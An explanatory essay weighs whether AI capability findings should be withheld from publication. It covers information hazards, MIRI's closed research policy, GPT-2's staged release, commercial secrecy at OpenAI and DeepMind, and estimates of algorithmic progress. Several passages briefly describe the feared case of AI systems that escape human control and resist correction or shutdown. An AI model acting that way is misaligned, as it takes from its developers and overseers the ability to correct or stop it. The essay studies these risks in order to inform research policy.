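# Keeping AI Capability Research Secret: The Security Record and the Case for Closed Publication

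## What a capability insight is and the argument for withholding it

Secrecy in AI capability research means withholding findings that would make artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable or cheaper to build. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve through experience with data, usually post their papers publicly online, and many add their code. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called openness the prevailing norm and said that it lets researchers build on one another's work, encourages collaboration, and helps theoretical progress reach many applications. They also asked whether researchers should delay publishing some findings, or never publish them, for security reasons. The large AI companies have since become more guarded. Some researchers and developers now want withholding to be the default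 for work that raises capabilities, arguing that publishing it hastens the arrival of dangerous systems.

### What goes into a model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called model weights. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of them. A program combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. To train a model, developers start with more or less random weights, run the model on examples, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this a huge number of times.

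Training an AI model requires compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, which for the largest models means many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Data is the material the model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how its weights change during training.

A capability insight belongs to the third input. It is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, calls this an algorithmic insight. The term covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes knowledge that any student of the subject can look up, such as backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error),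 unless a company has built it into something proprietary.

The best-known capability insight is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language models read a passage word by word in sequence, whereas the transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Model weights are not insights. When OpenAI built the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it published a paper on how the model worked but at first withheld the file of weights for the full version. Training data, such as the 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile, is not an insight either, but a better way of filtering or de-duplicating text at scale is.

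Someone who obtains the weights of a strong model can run it the same day if they have the hardware. An insight takes chips, data and engineers to use, but it can be applied to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival who had stolen the method before its publication would not have had a finished product, but could have made every later language model of its own much more usable. Weights and insights also overlap somewhat, since a close look at weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

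Insights have accounted for a good part of AI progress. The RAND team report that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Developers have meanwhile increased the compute they use to train the most advanced models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase "effective compute", the amount of compute that older, less efficient methods would need to match the same performance, more than tenfold a year.

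RAND sorts insights into three classes by the stage at which they apply:

- Training insights change what developers train or how they train it, as the transformer did, or as scaling laws do when they predict a model's performance from its size, its data and its compute.
- Post-training insights, such as learning from human feedback, improve a model after the main training run, typically at low cost.
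- Inference insights make a finished model run faster or answer better without retraining, for example by prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step.

### Degrees of openness

If a laboratory finds a way to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it has more than two choices about what to make public.

| Degree of openness | What the laboratory releases | What an outsider still has to find or supply |
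|---|---|---|
| Nothing said | Nothing | That there is anything to look for |
| Existence announced | A statement that it can now train more cheaply | The size of the gain and its source |
| Performance reported | The saving, measured on named tests | The source of the gain |
| Method sketched | A paragraph on the general idea | The details, by trial and error |
| Full method | A paper with the procedure and its settings | A working implementation |
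| Code | Software that carries out the training | Chips, data and a training run |
| Weights | A model trained in the new way | Hardware to run it |

Laboratories can also stop between these steps. Brundage and colleagues observe that groups often publish source code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make an algorithm work well in practice, or describe a whole system except for one part of how it handles data. They depict openness as a continuum in which an imitator needs less skill as the laboratory shares more. Sharing only part of the work makes misuse harder, but it also slows other researchers and hinders legitimate applications.

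The order is less strict at the bottom of the table than at the top. A developer can release a model's weights and keep the training method secret. Outsiders can then use the model but don't learn much about how to build the next one. For capability insights, the rows from the sketch to the code matter most.

Researchers seldom release everything behind a paper. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025), a survey of research on AI tools for programmers, covered 146 papers. Of these, 65 came with code, 57 with data and 15 with model weights, while 75 came with none of the three. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, likewise point out that few researchers always publish a system others can run, and that their reasons for not doing so are often practical or commercial and unrelated to danger.

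A laboratory also chooses when to release and to whom. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists options for research on synthetic media (machine-made images, audio, video and text). A laboratory can set a release date in advance, review the risk every few months, wait until somebody else publishes the same result, or release weaker versions before stronger ones. It can give access to everybody, to applicants it has checked, or to an informal circle of trusted groups. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) arranges similar options in tiers. One tier allows publication with the sensitive parts removed, and another allows sharing only with vetted researchers who want to replicate the work. Under a third, researchers announce at once that a result exists and why they are withholding it, then release the material when the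 risk has fallen.

Developers can also choose which subjects to be open about. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom treats openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions, so a developer might publish its safety methods and forecasts while keeping its training methods private. The case for withholding applies only to capability insights.

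### Information hazards and publication norms

The usual term for what worries advocates of secrecy is "information hazard," which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information. Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms against the benefits of the same information, so calling something an information hazard does not settle what to do about it.

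Three of Bostrom's categories bear on AI research. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone; his example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility among facts that are already public. For the laboratory with the cheaper training method, the code would be a data hazard and the one-paragraph sketch an idea hazard. Even the bare announcement reveals something useful, because, as Bostrom notes, a demonstration that something is possible can make others more likely to try to copy it and succeed. He also notes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable.

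A publication norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what they publish, when, and in how much detail. Conferences, journals, funders and employers can sustain a norm without any law by rewarding some conduct and discouraging other conduct. The expectation can be stronger for some parts of a project than for others. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, respondents rated separately how openly researchers should share items including their code, their training data and a high-level description of their methods. The highest rating was that researchers must share the item every time, and the next was that they need a very strong reason not to share it.

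That second answer describes an open default, in which researchers publish unless there is a case against it. Under a closed publication norm, capability insights stay private unless someone decides to release them. Such a norm still permits every degree of openness in the table, but those who want to publish have to make the case for it.

One reason to prefer the closed default is that a laboratory can later publish a harmless finding it withheld, but cannot recall a harmful one it published. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet. Once a technology has become easy to get and has proved worth using for harmful ends, society finds it much harder to deal with than before.

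### The argument in four premises

People who want a closed norm worry about two kinds of dangerous system. One kind helps people do mass harm, for example by giving someone without training the skills to make a biological weapon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention for this risk, because they take few resources to apply and a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is already public. The other kind escapes human control, so that it acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Some employees of the leading companies share this second fear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

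Secrecy is meant to reduce the two dangers in different ways. To prevent deliberate harm, it must keep the insight from people who would abuse it. Loss of control could happen without malice, since a careful and well-meaning company could build the system in question, and so could the laboratory that made the discovery, which still has the insight after withholding it. Secrecy is meant to reduce this danger by slowing development. If fewer developers have the insight, fewer can build such systems soon, and researchers get more time to learn how to control them.

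The argument for a closed publication norm then runs as follows.

1. Some capability insights bring dangerous systems nearer.
2. Withholding keeps those insights from others long enough to matter.
3. The time gained is worth more than what secrecy costs.
4. Researchers and laboratories can hold to the norm and pick the right findings to withhold.

The argument needs all four premises. The first is that some findings make a real difference to when dangerous systems arrive or to how many people can build them. Someone can accept this and still think most AI papers are harmless.

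The second premise is that an insight can be kept secret for long enough to make the delay useful. Other people may eventually steal it, hear of it from a departing employee or discover it themselves. How long is enough depends on what the delay is for. Whittlestone and Ovadya give the example of computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw withholds the details while the software's maker repairs it. A few months can be enough for that. Learning to control a new kind of AI system might take far longer.

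The third premise concerns the drawbacks of withholding. Other scientists cannot build on the withheld results or check the claims. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that a few research groups may gain disproportionate control over how the technology develops, and that the public may become alarmed if secrecy makes an advance look more threatening than it is. Someone who values open science for its own sake may give these drawbacks great weight, whatever the delay achieves.

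The fourth premise concerns people and institutions. Some groups may agree to hold back while others publish and gain an edge, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem." Choosing what to withhold is also hard, because research often advances in small steps with no obvious point where it becomes dangerous, and two papers that each look harmless can be harmful in combination.

People who disagree about secrecy may disagree about any one of these premises, or about when secrecy will be needed. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate beliefs about risk and about whether restriction works from beliefs about future needs. A researcher may think that no finding published this year is worth hiding, but expect far more capable systems soon and want a norm of secrecy in place before they arrive.

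## Who withholds AI research today and for what reasons

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Because it feared future AI systems, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default." It would usually make exceptions only when it expected a specific safety benefit from disclosure. Over the next seven years, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began to withhold research, increasingly for commercial reasons.

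### MIRI's closed programme

MIRI worried that its alignment research might accidentally make AI more capable. In 2017 it had started looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights during training. It hoped to find a method that would produce systems people could understand and direct, but the theory behind such a method might also be used to build more capable AI.

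Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, used two comparisons from mathematics to explain how publishing alignment theory could speed up capability research. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which controls rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. An alignment theory like that would be safe to share as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers arrived at machine learning, and a similar alignment theory could lead to new ways of building capable AI years after its publication. Soares thought it very hard to predict which ideas a given insight would unlock, and he concluded that MIRI should delay releases, possibly for a very long time. He granted that the worry mattered less if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, since MIRI's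 ideas would then have little time to influence capability research.

The policy was also meant to help MIRI's staff think. Soares and other researchers reported that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to work out. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long and tiresome approval process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before it went outside MIRI. They also expected to save the time they had spent explaining half-formed ideas to strangers.

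MIRI expected that withholding its research would make it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, to get useful criticism from outside, and to raise money from donors who could not see the work. It also expected other alignment researchers to lose the benefit of its results. MIRI called these drawbacks substantial but still predicted that the policy would speed up its research overall.

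Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought was left. Some staff left for other employers, and others stayed to try to rescue the research. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outsiders could not easily judge, because most of the work was still private.

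The evidence that secrecy helped MIRI is therefore weak. It consists of researchers' own early impressions, with no similar open programme for comparison. The programme's failure doesn't prove that secrecy did harm either, since many open research programmes on hard problems have also failed.

By 2022 MIRI was sharing more of its strategic thinking. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained the change in comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), an essay that MIRI had kept private since 2017. He wrote that MIRI had become less sure of the best path and now believed that candid discussion in the wider community improved the chances of a good outcome. Soares and Yudkowsky also had more time to write because they were no longer focused on their own alignment research.

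### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI brought the question to a much larger public in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced its policy. It had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news articles, spam and messages impersonating others. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, but released a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

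OpenAI disclosed the main capability insight in its announcement of GPT-2, which was a direct enlargement of an earlier model, with more than ten times as many weights and more than ten times as much data. OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped fewer of them would do so at first, and that the AI community would use the time to discuss what to do about such systems. It called its decision to limit the release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

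The company then released GPT-2 in stages, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, followed nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the largest version would no longer stop a motivated person.

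OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full version scored 6.91, only slightly higher than the previous version's 6.72. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone outside research doing so.

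Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare. OpenAI had watched public forums, where amateurs talk, and admitted that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing. The amateurs it found discussing misuse seemed to have picked up the idea from press coverage of OpenAI's own warning, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

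The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised how OpenAI had hinted at dangers. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted whether the fanfare was warranted. His institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

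### From misuse to competition

In March 2023 OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* but withheld most details of how it built the model. Most of the report's 98 pages cover what GPT-4 could do, where it failed and how OpenAI had tried to make it safe. The report discloses that GPT-4 is a transformer, that its training data included public and licensed material, and that OpenAI refined it with human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, and gives no further details of the dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

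A company can report a lot about a result without teaching a rival to reproduce it. OpenAI wrote that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It gave the general formula for the curve it fitted, but did not describe the training methods that made large and small models follow that curve so closely. Rivals learned that such predictions were possible and worth pursuing.

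The report did not rank its two reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did in an interview quoted that week in Mollman's *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023). Sutskever said that the company had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness, because AI would one day be extremely powerful and it made no sense to give such a thing away. But he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," so by his account OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's design secret mainly to stay ahead of other companies. In a clip from the following month, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI. He thought it would be irresponsible to open up the powerful models of the future, and said that existing models were not that capable.

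Critics suggested renaming OpenAI "ClosedAI." Mollman suggested that legal liability might also be a motive for secrecy, since artists were already suing the makers of image generators over copyrighted training data. A company that could face similar lawsuits has reason to keep quiet about its dataset, whatever it thinks about safety or competition.

Google had more reason than most to regret publishing openly because it had been slow to make money from the transformer, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers and made its internal review tougher. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the purpose was to keep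 competitors from benefiting from the research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's models performing badly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Nobody could learn how to build a stronger model from these findings, but the public might want to see them. Once a company reviews papers for their effect on its business, it can suppress this kind of research too.

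Some researchers may have left because of the new rules. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. The five current and former employees who explained the departures to her mainly gave other reasons, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Of those who left in the past year, 14 per cent went to OpenAI, which is hardly more open about its research. The publication rules probably mattered to some academics, but their effect can't be separated from that of money in these figures.

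### Three reasons to keep a secret

A company can withhold research for commercial reasons without believing that the research is dangerous. Sutskever said in 2023 that "there are many, many companies who want to do the same thing." An exclusive insight lets a company sell a better model, or sell the same one more cheaply, and a six-month embargo makes commercial sense if most of the profit comes early.

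Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy on grounds of national advantage in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power between the United States and China. In a chapter on lab security, he wrote that American companies were handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter." He thought capability insights needed protection even more urgently than weights, because researchers were already developing the key techniques, while the models most worth stealing did not yet exist. He wanted companies to vet their staff, cut their most sensitive data centres off from the internet and accept help from the government's security agencies. He also wanted the United States to build powerful AI quickly, arguing that a comfortable lead would let it give up some of that lead to work on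 safety when the risks became acute.

The safety case for secrecy rests on the danger of the technology itself. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an essay written after GPT-4's release, advises people not to do capability research at all. It recommends that those who insist on doing it work somewhere that can keep the results private, to avoid feeding an arms race that the author expects to "kill literally everyone." The essay also praises DeepMind for drawing less attention to its advances than it could have, probably to its own disadvantage.

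Suppose the laboratory with the cheaper training method is American. It will keep the method from its rivals if it cares about profit, or from China if it shares Aschenbrenner's concerns. In both cases, it will start training a stronger model. Someone who fears losing control of AI sees that model as dangerous whoever trains it, so for them secrecy is of little use unless the laboratory also restrains itself.

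Yudkowsky's position resembles Aschenbrenner's in that he too wanted somebody to have a lead. MIRI's 2017 strategy, which Bensinger quotes under Yudkowsky's essay, called for a project with "research closure," meaning it would keep its findings to itself. The project would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI wanted it to make alignment its top priority and to build a system with only the abilities needed to end the period of greatest danger. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted a lead in order to win a contest between countries, and safety was one of the things the winner could use it for.

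Yudkowsky later doubted that keeping research closed would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "3 months or 2 years later." He was pessimistic mainly because he did not think anyone would know how to make such a system safe in time.

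Outsiders often can't tell which motive a company has, since all three lead it to publish less. How the company uses its unpublished insights is better evidence. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up progress. It also trains some of the most capable models in the world, and withholding research does not slow that work, though it may slow other developers.

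### What developers publish now

OpenAI now releases less about how it builds its models than it did in 2020. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's models, traces the change from a long research paper for GPT-3, through the GPT-4 report, to scattered launch posts, model pages and system cards for the GPT-5 series. A system card describes a model's abilities, its risks and its developer's tests. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that it would do less traditional publishing and share more work on safety, policy and standards, which is roughly what happened.

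Anthropic publishes system cards and a good deal of safety research. In 2026, however, it judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws to release in full, and Sherwood News reports that it restricted the complete version to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had taken the same approach with GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was far stronger for Mythos, which had already found thousands of flaws.

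Meta and several Chinese companies have been more open. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and a long paper on how it trained Llama 3. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason through problems. DeepSeek kept its training data private. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model four months earlier but explained the training in less detail.

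## Which findings bring dangerous systems nearer

Other developers could use the reasoning training described in DeepSeek's R1 paper on their own models. A paper on a new schedule for adjusting weights during training is also capability research, but it may save almost no compute. The first premise holds only if some findings are like DeepSeek's. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on certain science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

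In Bostrom's terms, the settings of a large training run would be a data hazard, and the notion that rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it to reason at length would be an idea hazard. Attention hazards are easier to underestimate. A large developer could create one just by naming an old public technique that worked at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer that names the ones that do work at large scale spares its rivals many expensive experiments, even if it publishes no new idea.

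### Shared methods and a closer race

Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that the main long-term danger of openness in AI development is closer competition. He also expected openness to speed up AI development, but thought a small increase in openness would have only a modest effect.

The argument starts from the premise that developers differ in their algorithms, compute and data. If they share their algorithms and code, they differ only in compute and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose a method of controlling an advanced system takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could spend the six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place, possibly to somebody less careful. The same applies to safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes a system run a hundred times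 slower. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

Bostrom thought that if the dangerous stage was still far off, anything published now would have spread by then anyway. A developer might therefore publish early and close later. But a developer who keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Openness can intensify a race, but it can also ease one if rivals trust such a promise and so have less reason to rush.

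Bostrom shows that a lead makes it possible for a developer to pause, but not that the developer would do so. His argument also depends on algorithms contributing enough to progress that sharing them would let competitors catch up.

### How fast methods improve

The eight-month halving time that RAND reports comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pre-training, the main training run before any refinement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) equates their estimate to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period.

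Epoch AI's central estimate of threefold a year is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower without that assumption. The assumption is a problem for anybody studying secrecy, because secrecy works by making laboratories' methods differ.

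Later estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some gains from post-training. In 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues first estimated how much extra compute improves performance when methods stay the same, then attributed the remaining improvement to better methods and data, which gave a rate of sixfold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI's governance team, Scher (2025) chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast that requirement fell. The median of these lines gave a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold.

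| Estimate | What it rests on | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Its author's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Scher | Cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025, and earlier studies | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
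| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the extrapolation |

A reader of Scher's post objected that the result came from two models known for heavy use of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader still distrusted a method whose trend lines for single scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, but agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

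Scher's figure measures catch-up, the rate at which it becomes cheaper to match an existing model. Frontier progress, meaning how much the best models improve because of better methods, is a different quantity and harder to observe. It determines when a dangerous system first appears, while catch-up determines how many people can build one afterwards. Catch-up also depends on factors that a publication norm wouldn't change, since later developers know that the result is possible and can train on an earlier model's outputs. So Scher's figure can't be read as the contribution of published research.

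### Where the gains come from

A yearly average doesn't show whether progress came from thousands of small findings or a handful of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out. They define the gain from a new method as a function of scale, *f*(*C*), meaning that the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) of compute to match the old method's performance with *C*. For ordinary improvements, *f* is the same at every scale, but for a few it grows with *C*, which makes those methods more valuable to developers with more chips.

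Gundlach and colleagues first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most of the newer components improved compute efficiency by less than 1.5-fold, and only a handful approached or exceeded twofold. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer, produced a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, well below the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate results.

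They then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023, the team estimated a 352-fold advantage. The gain from one other change also grew with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the rule gave too little to the text. Their correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multiplications add up, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total.

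These experiments are small for the conclusions drawn from them. The largest model had 29 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation "heroic" because it spans five orders of magnitude. The team ran no tests on training data and left out post-training.

Data may be a serious omission. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Epoch's essay argues that design changes are unlikely to explain a gain that large, since the two models are not so different, and that most of it probably came from better data, including text generated by other models. The essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than an effect that depends on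 scale. If new ways of filtering and generating data account for much of recent progress, the gains may be spread over many more findings than the transformer's history suggests.

### What one insight is worth in time

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that cuts the compute for training by a factor of 1.5, near the top of what most of the tested components achieved. If methods improve threefold a year, the rest of the field needs this long to make up the same saving by other means:

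ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

That treats the compute available to other developers as fixed. If their compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the time shrinks:

ln 1.5 / ln 15 = 0.15 years, or about 1.8 months.

The longer delay applies to a group with a fixed budget, and the shorter one to large companies that keep buying chips. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year, the delays would be 6.6 and 2.1 months. At Epoch's guess of tenfold a year, they would be 2.1 and 1.2 months. On the RAND figures, a tenfold insight, roughly the estimate for early reasoning models, would be worth 25 months with fixed compute and 10 months with growing compute.

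The calculation assumes that both rates are smooth, that the saving is the same at every scale, and that it combines in full with everything else developers are doing. It also assumes that nobody else finds the method in the meantime, since a rival's discovery would end the delay early. The delay applies to everyone except the discoverer, who has the method from the first day.

A norm of secrecy would cover many findings, although keeping just one of this size secret seems hardly worthwhile. Ten such findings, if independent, would delay large companies by about 18 months if their gains multiplied in full, but Gundlach's experiments suggest that the gains would not. The threefold yearly rate is partly due to open publication, because laboratories built on one another's papers throughout the period. If most of them stopped publishing, the rate would probably fall and each secret would cause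 a longer delay, though nobody has measured the size of this effect.

### Small papers and large computers

Gundlach's results give sceptics of the first premise two good points: most papers change almost nothing, and compute is the real limit on progress.

The point about papers is largely right, at least for the kinds of component the team tested. It counts against a norm of hiding everything, but not against the premise. In practice, though, an important finding can look unimportant when it is new. If a method's advantage grows with scale, a small experiment will show a small advantage, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may have to use a great deal of compute before they can recognise it. Epoch AI similarly observes that learning from human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. A university group deciding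 whether to publish may have no way of telling whether its finding is important.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come mostly from applying larger compute budgets to a few old discoveries. They illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The series appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. At a very small scale, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ordinary improvement in chips would give over the same period.

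But better methods multiply the effect of compute. On the same extrapolation, a developer in 2023 with a huge budget but without the transformer would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match its rivals. The people who gain most from reading about such a method already own many chips. This supports Bostrom's worry about a close race between large developers much more than it supports the fear of a lone attacker with a published paper.

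Post-training, which small groups can afford, is the exception. Epoch's table includes a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times.

### Kinds of finding

Premise one is weakest for general efficiency gains, such as a better way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Each gain advances the field by weeks or months, and it improves a medical model as readily as a dangerous one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society is better off spreading such insights or controlling them. But the gains add up, and if Scher's rate of 20-fold a year held for two years, a developer could match today's best model with one four-hundredth of the compute. That might put such a model within reach of people nobody would trust with it.

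New paradigms are a better target for secrecy than incremental improvements. The transformer and reasoning training each let developers get more from the compute they had, and the advantage from a tenfold gain lasts several times as long as that from a 1.5-fold gain. New paradigms are also the findings most likely to qualify as idea hazards, because a short description gives a capable team most of what it needs.

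The yearly rates hardly matter for domain-specific dangerous abilities. If someone publishes a technique that makes an existing model much better at designing pathogens, the harm does not depend on how much compute the technique saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest judging such an insight by the capability it affects, since one that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Bostrom, who in 2017 favoured openness for the near term, thought that specific applications might justify exceptions and gave the code for autonomous weapons as an example. He added that most basic AI research is too general to sort in this way. The premise is strongest for findings that can be sorted, and a norm could cover them without affecting most of the field.

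Safety research can raise capabilities too, and alignment researchers have argued over whether learning from human feedback did more good than harm. Its critics say it turned awkward text predictors into products, attracting customers and investors whose money paid for more compute. Its defenders reply that getting a model to do what people want is the purpose of alignment research, and that companies would have looked for a similar method anyway. The estimates of algorithmic progress can't settle this, because such techniques make a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Their effect on investment appears in those estimates, if at all, as growth in compute.

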